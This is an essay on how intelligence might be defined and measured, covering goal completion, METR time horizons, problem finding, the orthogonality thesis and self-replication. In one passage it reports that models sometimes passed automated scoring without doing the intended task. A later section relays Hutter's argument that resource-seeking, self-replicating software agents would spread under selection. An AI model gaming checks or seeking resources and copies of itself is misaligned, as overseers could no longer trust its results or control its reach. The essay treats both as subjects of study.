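In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed measuring how small a target a system hits. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by the system's preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one that happened. If n out of N are at least as good, the system's optimisation power is

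log₂(N / n)

measured in bits. Hitting an outcome in the best half of the possibilities takes one bit, and hitting one in the best thousandth takes about ten.

Suppose a robot lays ten coins in a row, and its goal is to get as many heads as possible. There are 1,024 possible rows. If the robot produces ten heads, only one row is that good, so it has exerted 10 bits. If it produces nine heads, eleven rows are at least as good, so it has exerted about 6.5 bits.

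These figures depend on how we count outcomes and how the robot ranks them. If we count only the number of heads, ignoring which coins they are, there are eleven possible outcomes instead of 1,024, and ten heads is worth only about 3.5 bits. A robot that cares only about the first coin exerts one bit by laying ten heads, because half of all rows are equally good by its ranking. If the robot wants tails, ten heads is the worst possible row and is worth 0 bits.

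The coin example has one natural way to count outcomes, but the real world offers many. When a doctor cures a patient, we could count two possible outcomes, "cured" and "not cured", or we could count every possible arrangement of the atoms in the patient's body. The second count gives an enormous number of bits, nearly all of them irrelevant to medicine. Measures that depend on a reference machine have much the same problem, since they also need someone to specify how much of the space of possibilities each thing takes up.

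Optimisation power can be measured from a single outcome, which is an advantage but also makes it vulnerable to luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by saying yes. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round thirteen. A dim player who has not spotted the pattern might say no and survive. This outcome ranks higher, so he would be credited with more bits of optimisation power than the sensible player. Repeating the measurement in many different situations helps reduce the effect of luck, and universal intelligence does something similar by averaging over environments.

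A system can hit a small target without thinking, and not only by luck. A ball that rolls into a valley ends up at the lowest point nearly every time. If the ball "prefers" to be low, it has a lot of optimisation power. Most people would say the ball has no preferences, but we need grounds for saying so.

### Who decides what a system's goal is?

The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak describes how Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, accepted this definition as a starting point but asked how we know that something has a goal. For example, is a thermostat trying to keep a house warm?

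Sutton, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that whether a system has a goal depends partly on how an observer finds it useful to understand that system. Someone who lives in a house does well to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the temperature at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about switches and wires. Sutton calls a system goal-seeking if we understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

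A description of a system's goal is useful only if it helps us predict what the system will do next. Otherwise, an observer could say afterwards that whatever a system did was exactly what it wanted, and every system would be perfect at completing its goals. If you put a hot lamp beside the thermostat, the heating goes off and the house gets cold. You would predict this if you thought the thermostat's goal was to keep its own sensor at 20 degrees, but you would predict the opposite if you thought its goal was a warm house. When a cat is chasing a mouse, you can block one route after another and still predict what the cat will do from its goal, which you couldn't do from a list of its past movements. A wall across the slope simply stops the ball, so we have good reason to credit the cat with a goal but not the ball.

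In some cases, two observers might describe the same system equally well with different goals. A tester can avoid much of this problem by setting the goal herself. She then needs to know only whether the system produced the outcome she specified, not what goals it really has. But failure becomes weaker evidence than success, because a system may be able to reach the goal and still not pursue it. A rat that has just eaten may not run the maze, and a language model may refuse a request that it could easily carry out. Where a system's goals come from is a separate question, which belongs with creating goals.

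### Competence and intelligence

The ability to complete goals depends partly on bodies, tools or position. A woman who loses the use of her legs can achieve fewer goals than before, but she is no less intelligent. A president can achieve things that a more intelligent person who doesn't hold office cannot. An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner, which no individual could build alone, and some people conclude that companies are already superintelligent. We could call this whole ability "competence" and keep "intelligence" for one of its causes. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" seems to have the same purpose.

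The usual reply is to keep everything else equal. If two people work on the same problem with the same computer and the same information, differences in their physical ability or job titles shouldn't matter much. Legg and Hutter's framework partly does this by connecting every agent to its environment through a simple exchange of symbols. This works well for comparing two chess programs, but it's much harder for a crow and an octopus, because a puzzle designed for a beak poses a different problem to an animal with eight arms. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses.

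Testers usually connect a language model to other software that lets it run commands, read files and continue for many steps. The same model completes more tasks with better software, so the score measures the model and the software together. Finding out how much of the score is due to the model requires testing the same model with different software.

Another version of the objection concerns how a system produces its answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that if a machine does well across a huge range of environments, "we simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. This is a good answer for measuring competence but a less good one for explaining why a system succeeds, because a table contains only the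 answers that somebody worked out beforehand. In practice, limits on resources rule the machine out, since its table would be too large to build.

Tests of completing goals measure competence directly. They are good evidence about intelligence only when the systems being compared have similar means of acting, and that condition is easier to meet for two computer programs than for two species.

### Measuring instrumental goals instead

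The AI researcher Jessica Taylor objects to judging all agents by one fixed goal, including Hutter's reward. If a very capable machine's only goal is to make paperclips, it would be as wrong to call it stupid for collecting little reward as for making few staples.

Taylor's proposal distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. Some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they help with almost any final goal. The paperclip machine and a rival that makes staples would both benefit from plenty of energy, for example. Taylor suggests, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. We could then compare the two machines by how well they obtain energy and other resources, without knowing their final goals.

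The proposal avoids some obvious counterexamples by saying "tends to". Somebody who inherits a fortune has achieved a convergent instrumental goal by luck, but she would not achieve it in most of the situations we might have put her in. Taylor compares this to Hutter's practice of testing an agent across many environments.

The proposal works less well for agents with modest or unusual goals. A brilliant mathematician who only wants to finish one proof may never acquire money or influence. Taylor accepts that a very impatient agent would probably score low, because it would spend little time gathering resources, and so would an agent whose goal was to die as fast as possible. She thinks these goals do affect an agent's intelligence. But it seems more natural to say that an impatient agent can be extremely clever at getting what it wants quickly, in which case its low score would reflect its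 goals rather than its ability.

Some tasks also have no later stage in which resources would be useful. A system that answers a single mathematics question and then stops has no use for extra energy afterwards, but its answer can still be good or bad. Instrumental goals also need weights. If one agent is better at obtaining energy and another at gaining influence, somebody has to decide how much energy is worth how much influence. Taylor's measure is therefore most promising for ambitious agents that operate for a long time, especially when nobody knows their final goals.

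### METR's time horizons

The best-known practical measure of completing goals comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and models are usually several times faster than that on the tasks they complete.

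METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The difficulty of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

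P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, for illustration, the model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

This measures the completion of given goals in one broad area of work. METR has found similar growth in other areas but different horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within the test suite, length accounts for only part of a task's difficulty. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

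*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for the period since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158).

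By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because when a model succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The human times for the longest tasks were also less certain. When METR (2026) released this version of the suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

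On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

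The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could become 5 or 28 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor. The doubling time would be biased, however, if METR's strongest experts attempted the hardest tasks, making those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

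Doubling a horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

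Automatic scoring causes another problem, because a model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In those cases, the models had completed the goal that the scoring program checked instead of the one the testers intended.

METR has begun to include tasks that no program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one new task is to design an evaluation that METR's own researchers would find useful, and that they judged none of the AI designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Still, a model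 with a horizon of a week on checkable software tasks can be much weaker at work that depends on judgement, so a single time horizon cannot measure the general ability to complete goals.

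## Creating goals

METR's testers choose every task, so a model can reach a very long time horizon without deciding what to work on. People use "creating goals" to mean three different abilities.

In 1935 Herbert Simon, later a pioneer of AI and a Nobel laureate in economics, was a student at the University of Chicago. His professor wanted to know how school boards and city governments worked together. Simon (1987) recalls in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that he studied public recreation in Milwaukee, where he examined how officials divided money between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities on them. Understanding the budget was an instrumental goal that Simon derived from his professor's question, and it would have been a bad choice if it had not helped to answer that question.

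According to economic theory, officials should divide the money so that the next dollar would do equal good in either place. Simon saw nobody reasoning like this, and he didn't see how anyone could, because there was no obvious way to weigh better leaders against better-kept playgrounds. This led him to ask, without being prompted, how people decide when they can't follow the theory. Noticing or formulating a problem worth solving is called problem finding.

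Simon was still working on that question 52 years later. If at some point he began to care about understanding human decisions for its own sake, and would have carried on even if it brought him no money or reputation, then he had adopted a new final goal. Someone can find an excellent problem without adopting a new final goal. For example, a consultant may point out a question her client should have been asking and then forget about it.

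### Problem finding as part of intelligence

Most definitions of intelligence cover solving problems but not finding them. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the reward, so an agent that invents a problem scores higher only if doing so brings in more reward. However well a system answers our questions, it arguably lacks something important if it never asks its own.

Rao (2017), in *Intelligence Reconsidered*, complains that these definitions treat thinking as a tool to be put down once the job is done. He mentions a sea creature that uses its brain to find a good rock, attaches itself and then eats the brain, which is sensible if thinking is only a tool. Rao proposes that intelligence is "the ability to think interesting thoughts", meaning thoughts that are enjoyable to think. But he also writes that a mediocre intelligence with interesting thoughts will probably do more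 thinking than a stellar one that is bored, so "mediocre" and "stellar" must refer to some other ability. Enjoyment seems to be a reason some people keep looking for problems, not a measure of how good they are at finding them.

The best-known evidence about problem finding comes from the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. They liked a remark by Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld that formulating a problem "is often more essential than its solution", and wanted to observe people formulating problems. Their 1971 report on art students opens Csikszentmihalyi's *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014).

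The 31 students, all men, were in their third or fourth year at a leading American art school. One at a time, they entered a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a velvet hat and a gear shift. Each student moved whichever objects he liked to a second table, arranged them and made a drawing. An observer took notes and photographs throughout.

Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels scored problem finding mainly by three measures of what a student did before he began to draw. The first was the number of objects he touched. The second was the average popularity rank of the objects he picked, with ranks running from 1 for the book, which students chose most often, to 25.5 for a lens, which they chose least. The third was how he handled the objects: 1 point if he just moved them across, 2 if he felt their weight or texture, 3 if he experimented with them (by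 looking through a prism, for instance) and 5 if he did both. His combined score was 1, plus 1 for each measure on which he was above the median.

Five artists and critics, who did not know whose drawings they were looking at, then rated each drawing. The correlations were as follows.

| Behaviour before drawing | Originality | Craftsmanship | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects touched | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
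| Unusualness of objects chosen | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Exploration of the objects | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Combined score | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.54 is high for a psychological study, but with 31 students the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.75. Individual judges also didn't agree very well on originality (0.31, where 1 would be perfect), although their combined rating was more reliable, at 0.69. A drawing of a lens may look original simply because nobody else drew one, but this can't be the whole explanation, because exploration predicted originality better than the choice of unusual objects did.

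Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels treat touching many objects as a visible sign of a process that normally happens in an artist's head, not as a cause of originality. They limit their conclusion to cultures that prize originality, and suspect that through most of history originality did artists more harm than good.

The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after they graduated. Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* reports that the problem finders were far more successful, and that eight of the eleven students with the lowest scores had left art. *Expertise in Musical Improvisation and Creativity* notes that tests of divergent thinking, which typically ask for as many ideas as possible, did not predict success in the same research. This is some evidence that problem finding differs from having lots of ideas.

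But a career is a rough indicator of ability. In the larger group the researchers studied at the school, women scored higher than men on the creativity tests, and their teachers thought them more promising. Csikszentmihalyi reports that eighteen years after graduation, none of the women was known professionally, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. He concluded that studying individuals alone could not explain creative success.

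Simon thought that problem finding needs no theory of its own. In his view, a scientist who formulates a problem is searching through possible problems, much as a chess player searches through possible moves. Surprise often starts the search, as it did for him in Milwaukee. He and his colleagues wrote programs that rediscovered scientific laws from data, and one of them, KEKADA, reacted to unexpected results by searching for an explanation.

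Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned discovered problems into presented ones. The original scientists had to work out which information mattered, while Simon gave his programs the right information. This is a good objection to the programs, and Simon admitted he had not worked out what KEKADA would need to find his own problem of 1935. Simon may still be right about the process, but even then people could differ in how well they search for problems, just as someone can use the same kind of reasoning in chess and medicine but be good at one and bad at the other.

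### Tests on machines

Some AI researchers build agents that set their own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair

g = (z, R)

where z is a compact representation of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm with some blocks, z might be the place where the red block should end up, and R might be 1 when the block is within a centimetre of that place and 0 otherwise. Engineers usually supply both. An autotelic agent generates z for itself, tries to reach the goal, uses R to score the attempt and learns from the result.

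The agent also needs a way to choose among the endless goals it could generate. One option is to favour goals on which it is making the most learning progress. Suppose the robot's success rate has stayed at 95% for stacking two blocks and risen from 20% to 35% for stacking four, and it has never managed to stack forty. It should practise with four, because two are too easy and forty too hard for it to make much progress.

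This is a form of problem finding, since the agent picks goals worth practising. But its designers decided what makes a goal worth practising. A robot that favours learning progress cannot decide that learning is dull and pursue something else, so it does not adopt new final goals as Simon might have.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, started from the goals that people invent. They put participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each one to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. They collected 98 usable games and translated each by hand into a short program that could score someone's play.

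The games showed a lot of common sense. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody tried to stack balls. One participant told players to throw a large beach ball onto the bin because it would not fit inside. The five most common components made up almost half of all the components in the games, but half of the 126 different components appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues then wrote a program to generate new games. It learned a "fitness" score from 89 features by comparing the human games with corrupted versions of them. It then repeatedly altered games and kept the fittest of each kind. A hundred people rated a sample without knowing where each game came from. For generated games of the same kind as some human game, the ratings did not differ significantly from those of the human games on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. On a five-point scale, people rated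 generated games of new kinds about 1.4 points less human-like than the human games and about one point less fun to play. Some of these games had sensible parts that did not fit together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

The program is also doing a kind of problem finding, with fitness measured by resemblance to human games. Games with higher fitness seemed more human-like and more fun but less creative, probably because they were more typical. The program never plays its games or wants to, so the experiment does not test whether a machine can adopt a final goal.

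*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) appears to test problem finding, because it defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model under test only proposes experiments and draws conclusions, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

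Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task, and compared models with the best attempt. If the best expert attempt needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

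This is an impressive result about deriving instrumental goals. Jaffe and Sherburn set the problem and the score, and each experiment is a means of raising that score. They say they do not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. *TastyBench*, a related post, calls that ability strategic taste, or picking which mountain to climb, and contrasts it with tactical taste, or choosing how to climb it, which is what TasteVal measures.

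Two further experiments by Jaffe and Sherburn come closer to testing problem finding. In the first, they hid the scoring method on four tasks, so models had to work out what counted as progress. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see the scoring method. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. In the second, they had a model check 540 submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It found none among the human experts' submissions either, so this doesn't show that the models are less inventive than people, and the tasks may not reward invention.

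*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested strategic taste more directly by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time at first. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by having the researchers discuss their disagreements and then keeping only pairs with confident ratings and a large gap in score. So even experts in one field can barely agree on which problems to pursue, except in the clearest cases. The test also covers only judging proposals, and coming up with a good one may be harder.

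### What makes a created goal good?

To score a created goal, a tester needs a standard of good goals, and each of the obvious standards causes trouble.

An evaluator could judge a goal by how well it serves some further goal. This works well for instrumental goals, and TasteVal does it by checking whether experiments raise the score. But this measures how well the system completes the further goal, which makes creating goals a special case of completing them. For example, if she tells a system to find a problem whose solution would reduce deaths from malaria, and it finds one, it has completed a goal that she gave it.

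She could reward novelty instead, but then random goals would score well. Nobody has ever tried to balance a velvet hat on a gear shift at 3:07 every Tuesday, but doing so would be pointless. The art students' scores for unusual objects have the same weakness. A student who picked his objects at random would have an average rank of about 14, higher than the typical student's, because the popular objects have the low ranks. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels also had judges look at the finished drawings, so they did not rely on this measure alone.

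Human judges can reject silly goals, but their verdicts depend on the taste of their time and, as with the research proposals, they often disagree. The tester could instead wait to see what a goal leads to. Simon's question about decisions proved extremely fruitful, and its 52-year record is much better evidence than a panel's opinion in 1935 would have been. But waiting is too slow for testing a new AI model, and the record partly measures how good Simon was at answering the question. Learning progress is faster to measure and excludes most random goals, since a robot learns nothing useful from trying to predict television static, but this method also judges goals by a further goal, learning.

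Problem finding can still be tested even if creating goals reduces to completing them. A tester can give every system the same broad aim, such as "find something about this data that would surprise an expert", and see which one comes back with the best question. The aim is so broad that the task is mostly to choose what to ask. The tester could learn something that she would miss with fixed questions, as long as she states how she judges the questions and doesn't claim that her standard covers every good one.

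This solution doesn't work for adopting final goals. By definition, a final goal doesn't serve any other goal, so a tester has nothing of the system's own to check a new one against. She could use her own values, but then a system would score highly for agreeing with her.

### Bostrom's thesis and Taylor's dissent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal", meaning that in principle more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal, and final goals are not part of intelligence.

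In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be stupid would not remain intelligent for long. He also excludes goals that are too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

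One of Armstrong's arguments concerns AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's ranking. AIXI works equally well with any reward, so it can pursue any goal that can be turned into a reward. Because AIXI could never run on a real computer, he adds an argument about people. Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal has to believe that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve that goal however hard it tried, which he finds very implausible. This argument shows that the skills needed to reach one goal are mostly useful for others. It is weaker evidence about *final* goals, because people who make paperclips to win a prize ultimately want the prize.

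Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean how effectively an agent achieves its goals in general. On this definition, adopting a final goal is never an exercise of intelligence. Some philosophers would object that reason favours certain final goals. Alan Gewirth, for example, argued that any agent who doesn't respect the freedom and well-being of others is being inconsistent. If he were right, adopting cruelty as a final goal would be a mistake, and avoiding such mistakes could count as part of intelligence. Armstrong sets aside the general dispute over moral truth because experiments can't currently resolve it.

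Jessica Taylor, who proposed measuring agents by their instrumental goals, thinks that "orthogonal" is a bad metaphor. She points out that "could in principle" is ambiguous. Perhaps an agent exists, in the mathematical sense, for every combination of intelligence and goal, but some combinations are much more natural and likely than others. She also considers a stronger version of the thesis, on which giving an intelligent agent a particular goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it. As she reads it, this implies roughly that

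length of the agent's program ≈ length for its intelligence + length for its goal + a constant

so that one could swap the goal and leave everything else alone.

Taylor doubts that real agents divide so neatly. Some goals are too complex for a simple agent to represent. For example, a bacterium can't want to prove a theorem. An agent also changes the concepts it uses to describe its goals as it becomes more intelligent. A man whose deepest aim is to please the spirit of a river might learn enough about rivers to stop believing in the spirit. He might then start caring about the river itself, or about the people who live beside it, or he might give up the aim completely. His new knowledge doesn't determine which of these he should do, but he can't carry on as before.

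Armstrong and Taylor can both be largely right. A highly intelligent agent with a very strange goal may be possible even if most intelligent agents would end up wanting other things, just as adults of nearly any height can have nearly any weight even though tall people tend to be heavier. This correlation would make final goals relevant to predicting what intelligent agents will do, but it would not make them part of intelligence.

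Taylor's example of changing concepts suggests that intelligence could include the skill of noticing that a goal no longer makes sense and working out what might replace it. Someone could test whether the man sees that his beliefs and his aim no longer fit together. But a more intelligent judge would not necessarily be better at deciding whether he ought to choose the river or the people. A tester can try to describe a system's final goals, which is hard even when the system is a thermostat, but she can't rank them from worse to better without bringing in her own values.

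## Self-replication

Self-replication is the making of copies that can make further copies. None of the definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected includes it, but some people who start from biology think intelligence begins with it.

Producing more of something isn't enough to count as self-replication. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives the example of red dye, which spreads through a glass of water until all the water is red, though nobody would call the dye a self-replicating organism. The surroundings also contribute to the copying. A strand of DNA on a glass slide doesn't replicate, because it needs the machinery of a cell to copy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) compares this to a photocopier, which does all the copying even though we only care about the page.

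The ability to replicate is different from the tendency to do so, and both are different from success at persisting. A couple who decide against having children have the ability but not the tendency. A dandelion has both, but it leaves no descendants if all its seeds land on concrete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* makes the same point about organisms that are disposed to reproduce but, through bad luck, never do. Something can also persist for a long time without replicating, as a granite boulder does.

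### Von Neumann's automaton

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine exactly like itself. Such a machine would need a plan to build from. If the plan is part of the machine, it seems the plan must include a plan of itself, which must include another plan, and so on forever.

Von Neumann solved this in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple parts float in large numbers. The machine in the reservoir has three components:

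- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without following it.
- The controller, C, makes A build the machine and B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.

The constructor, copier and controller together form a machine, D, which is given a description of itself, written I(D). The constructor follows I(D) and builds a second D. The copier then duplicates I(D), and the controller inserts the duplicate into the second D. There are now two complete machines, and the second can repeat the process.

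I(D) describes D but not itself, so the endless series of plans never starts. The machine follows the description to build the new body, then copies the description like any other object. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He also saw how inherited changes could arise. A random change to I(D) will usually ruin the machine, but the description can also cover an extra device F, which the machine builds along with its copy. A change to the part about F alters the device without preventing replication.

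Von Neumann later designed a version on a grid of cells, each of which could be in any of 29 states. Agüera y Arcas writes in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that nobody ran it on a computer until 1994. The machine took up 6,329 cells, its description took up about 23 times as many, and making one copy took 63 billion steps.

The constructor builds whatever the description specifies, so it could produce clocks if someone gave it a description of a clock. It never has to find anything out, because the description already contains all the information it needs. The machine can therefore replicate without being clever, although von Neumann had to be extremely clever to design it.

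### The case for counting replication

The simplest argument for including replication is that natural intelligence exists because it helped organisms survive and reproduce. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, writes that "biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive". Every organism faces the challenge of staying alive whether or not anyone is testing it, unlike the puzzles on an intelligence test, which human testers choose. Things also matter to an organism, because it depends on its surroundings and can die. Bruiger thinks a machine without such needs is only a tool, and that its intelligence belongs to its makers.

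This would at least give us a standard that wasn't designed around human beings. But Bruiger also writes that all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent". If that is so, we can't use the standard to judge whether a crow is more intelligent than an oak, because both are alive. We could rank them by how long they survive, but then the oak would rank higher. Survival is also not the same as replication, since a Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns.

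In the interview *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* (Crockett, 2025), Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas defines life by what it does, as matter that computes and modifies itself and can grow, repair itself and make copies that inherit its features. Following von Neumann, he argues that anything that builds itself from an internal code is literally a computer. He defines intelligence as the ability to model the world, oneself and others, and to predict what they will do, so as to "persist through time". On this view, every living system is intelligent because it must do some of this modelling and prediction.

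His best argument challenges the view that intelligence arrived late, with brains. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he suggests that intelligence is the general capacity to respond to an environment in a way that keeps you in existence. Bacteria have no neurons, but they respond to their surroundings in ways that keep them alive, so he sees little sense in denying that they are intelligent.

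Some bacteria do behave flexibly. One species glows inside the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid but stays dark in open water. Each bacterium constantly releases a signalling chemical, which drifts away in the sea but builds up when many bacteria crowd together inside the squid. When the concentration is high enough, they start to glow. This is a simple way of detecting where they are, and it seems reasonable to call it a small amount of intelligence.

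But here the intelligence lies in detecting and responding, and the response helps with replication. Agüera y Arcas also considers today's AI systems clearly intelligent because they model and predict, not because they copy themselves. So even on his account, something can be intelligent without replicating.

### Replicators that appear by chance

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) have also studied how replication begins. In *Computational Life*, they filled simulated "soups" with random programs. In one version, each program is a string of 64 bytes. The computer repeatedly picks two strings at random, joins them, runs the result as one program that can rewrite itself, then splits it and returns both halves to the soup. The simulation doesn't reward programs for anything, but programs that copy themselves tend to appear and take over. Agüera y Arcas sees this as purpose emerging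 from nothing, because whatever propagates itself persists.

A follow-up he co-wrote makes the first replicators look less remarkable. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that can test any program for replication, and counted how many programs they had to check before they found a replicator. The soup took about 5 million on average, and completely random strings took 29 million. But only a few of the possible bytes are working instructions, and when they drew half the bytes from these, random strings took only about 450,000. Random sampling can therefore produce a replicator after fewer checks than the soup. Programs must still interact for a replicator to spread.

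A program that comes directly from a random generator has no ancestors that solved problems, and it doesn't need to predict anything to copy itself. Agüera y Arcas could reply that it isn't alive by his definition, since it doesn't grow or heal. Then replication is not enough for intelligence even on his view, and intelligence must also depend on the other parts of his definition of life.

Replication and computation are also less closely linked than von Neumann's machine suggests. Cotler and colleagues designed a grid world in which machines can carry out any computation but nothing can replicate except in a trivial sense. The machines move along a tape and mark their territory with arrows. Any machine that comes close to another, or enters its territory, stops permanently, so no machine can pass on the information needed to make a working copy. Conversely, simple patterns called Langton's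 loops replicate but cannot carry out every computation.

### Hutter on competing minds

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) asked what superintelligent machines would do. He listed many activities that might be signs of intelligence, including self-replication, learning as much as possible, gaining power over others and searching for the meaning of life. He thought rationality makes no sense without a goal, so he asked who would set the machines' goals.

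Hutter's answer was that in the long run nobody would, because selection would take over. In a society of software agents that share limited computing power, agents that seek more of it will tend to get more than agents with other goals. They will spread while the others die out, until nearly all the remaining agents are competing for resources. There, Hutter writes, "the ability to survive and replicate is a key trait of intelligence". He adds that this ability isn't sufficient, because bacteria are very good at surviving and replicating but not very intelligent. He also thinks intelligence would need a quite different definition in a world with only one mind, or in a society that had brought competition under control.

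This is a good argument about which goals would become common, but it doesn't show that the agents that spread are more intelligent. Suppose two agents are equally good at everything except replication. One copies itself once a day, as does each of its copies, and the other never copies itself. After ten days there are 1,024 of the first kind and still one of the second. Almost all the agents now want to replicate, but they are no better at solving problems than the original two.

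Hutter notes that the connection between intelligence and reproduction can reverse. Greater intelligence seems to have meant more offspring among the primate ancestors of humans, but he reports that it goes with having fewer children among people today.

### Bacteria, viruses, mules and mathematicians

Agüera y Arcas and Hutter draw opposite conclusions from bacteria, so a computer virus is a clearer example. A simple virus inserts its code into other programs, and does so again whenever one of them runs. It can spread to millions of machines without learning anything about them, and if a small change to the operating system blocks it, it just repeats the same steps. Bruiger might fairly say that any intelligence here belongs to the programmer, but then skill at replicating is not a measure of the replicator's intelligence.

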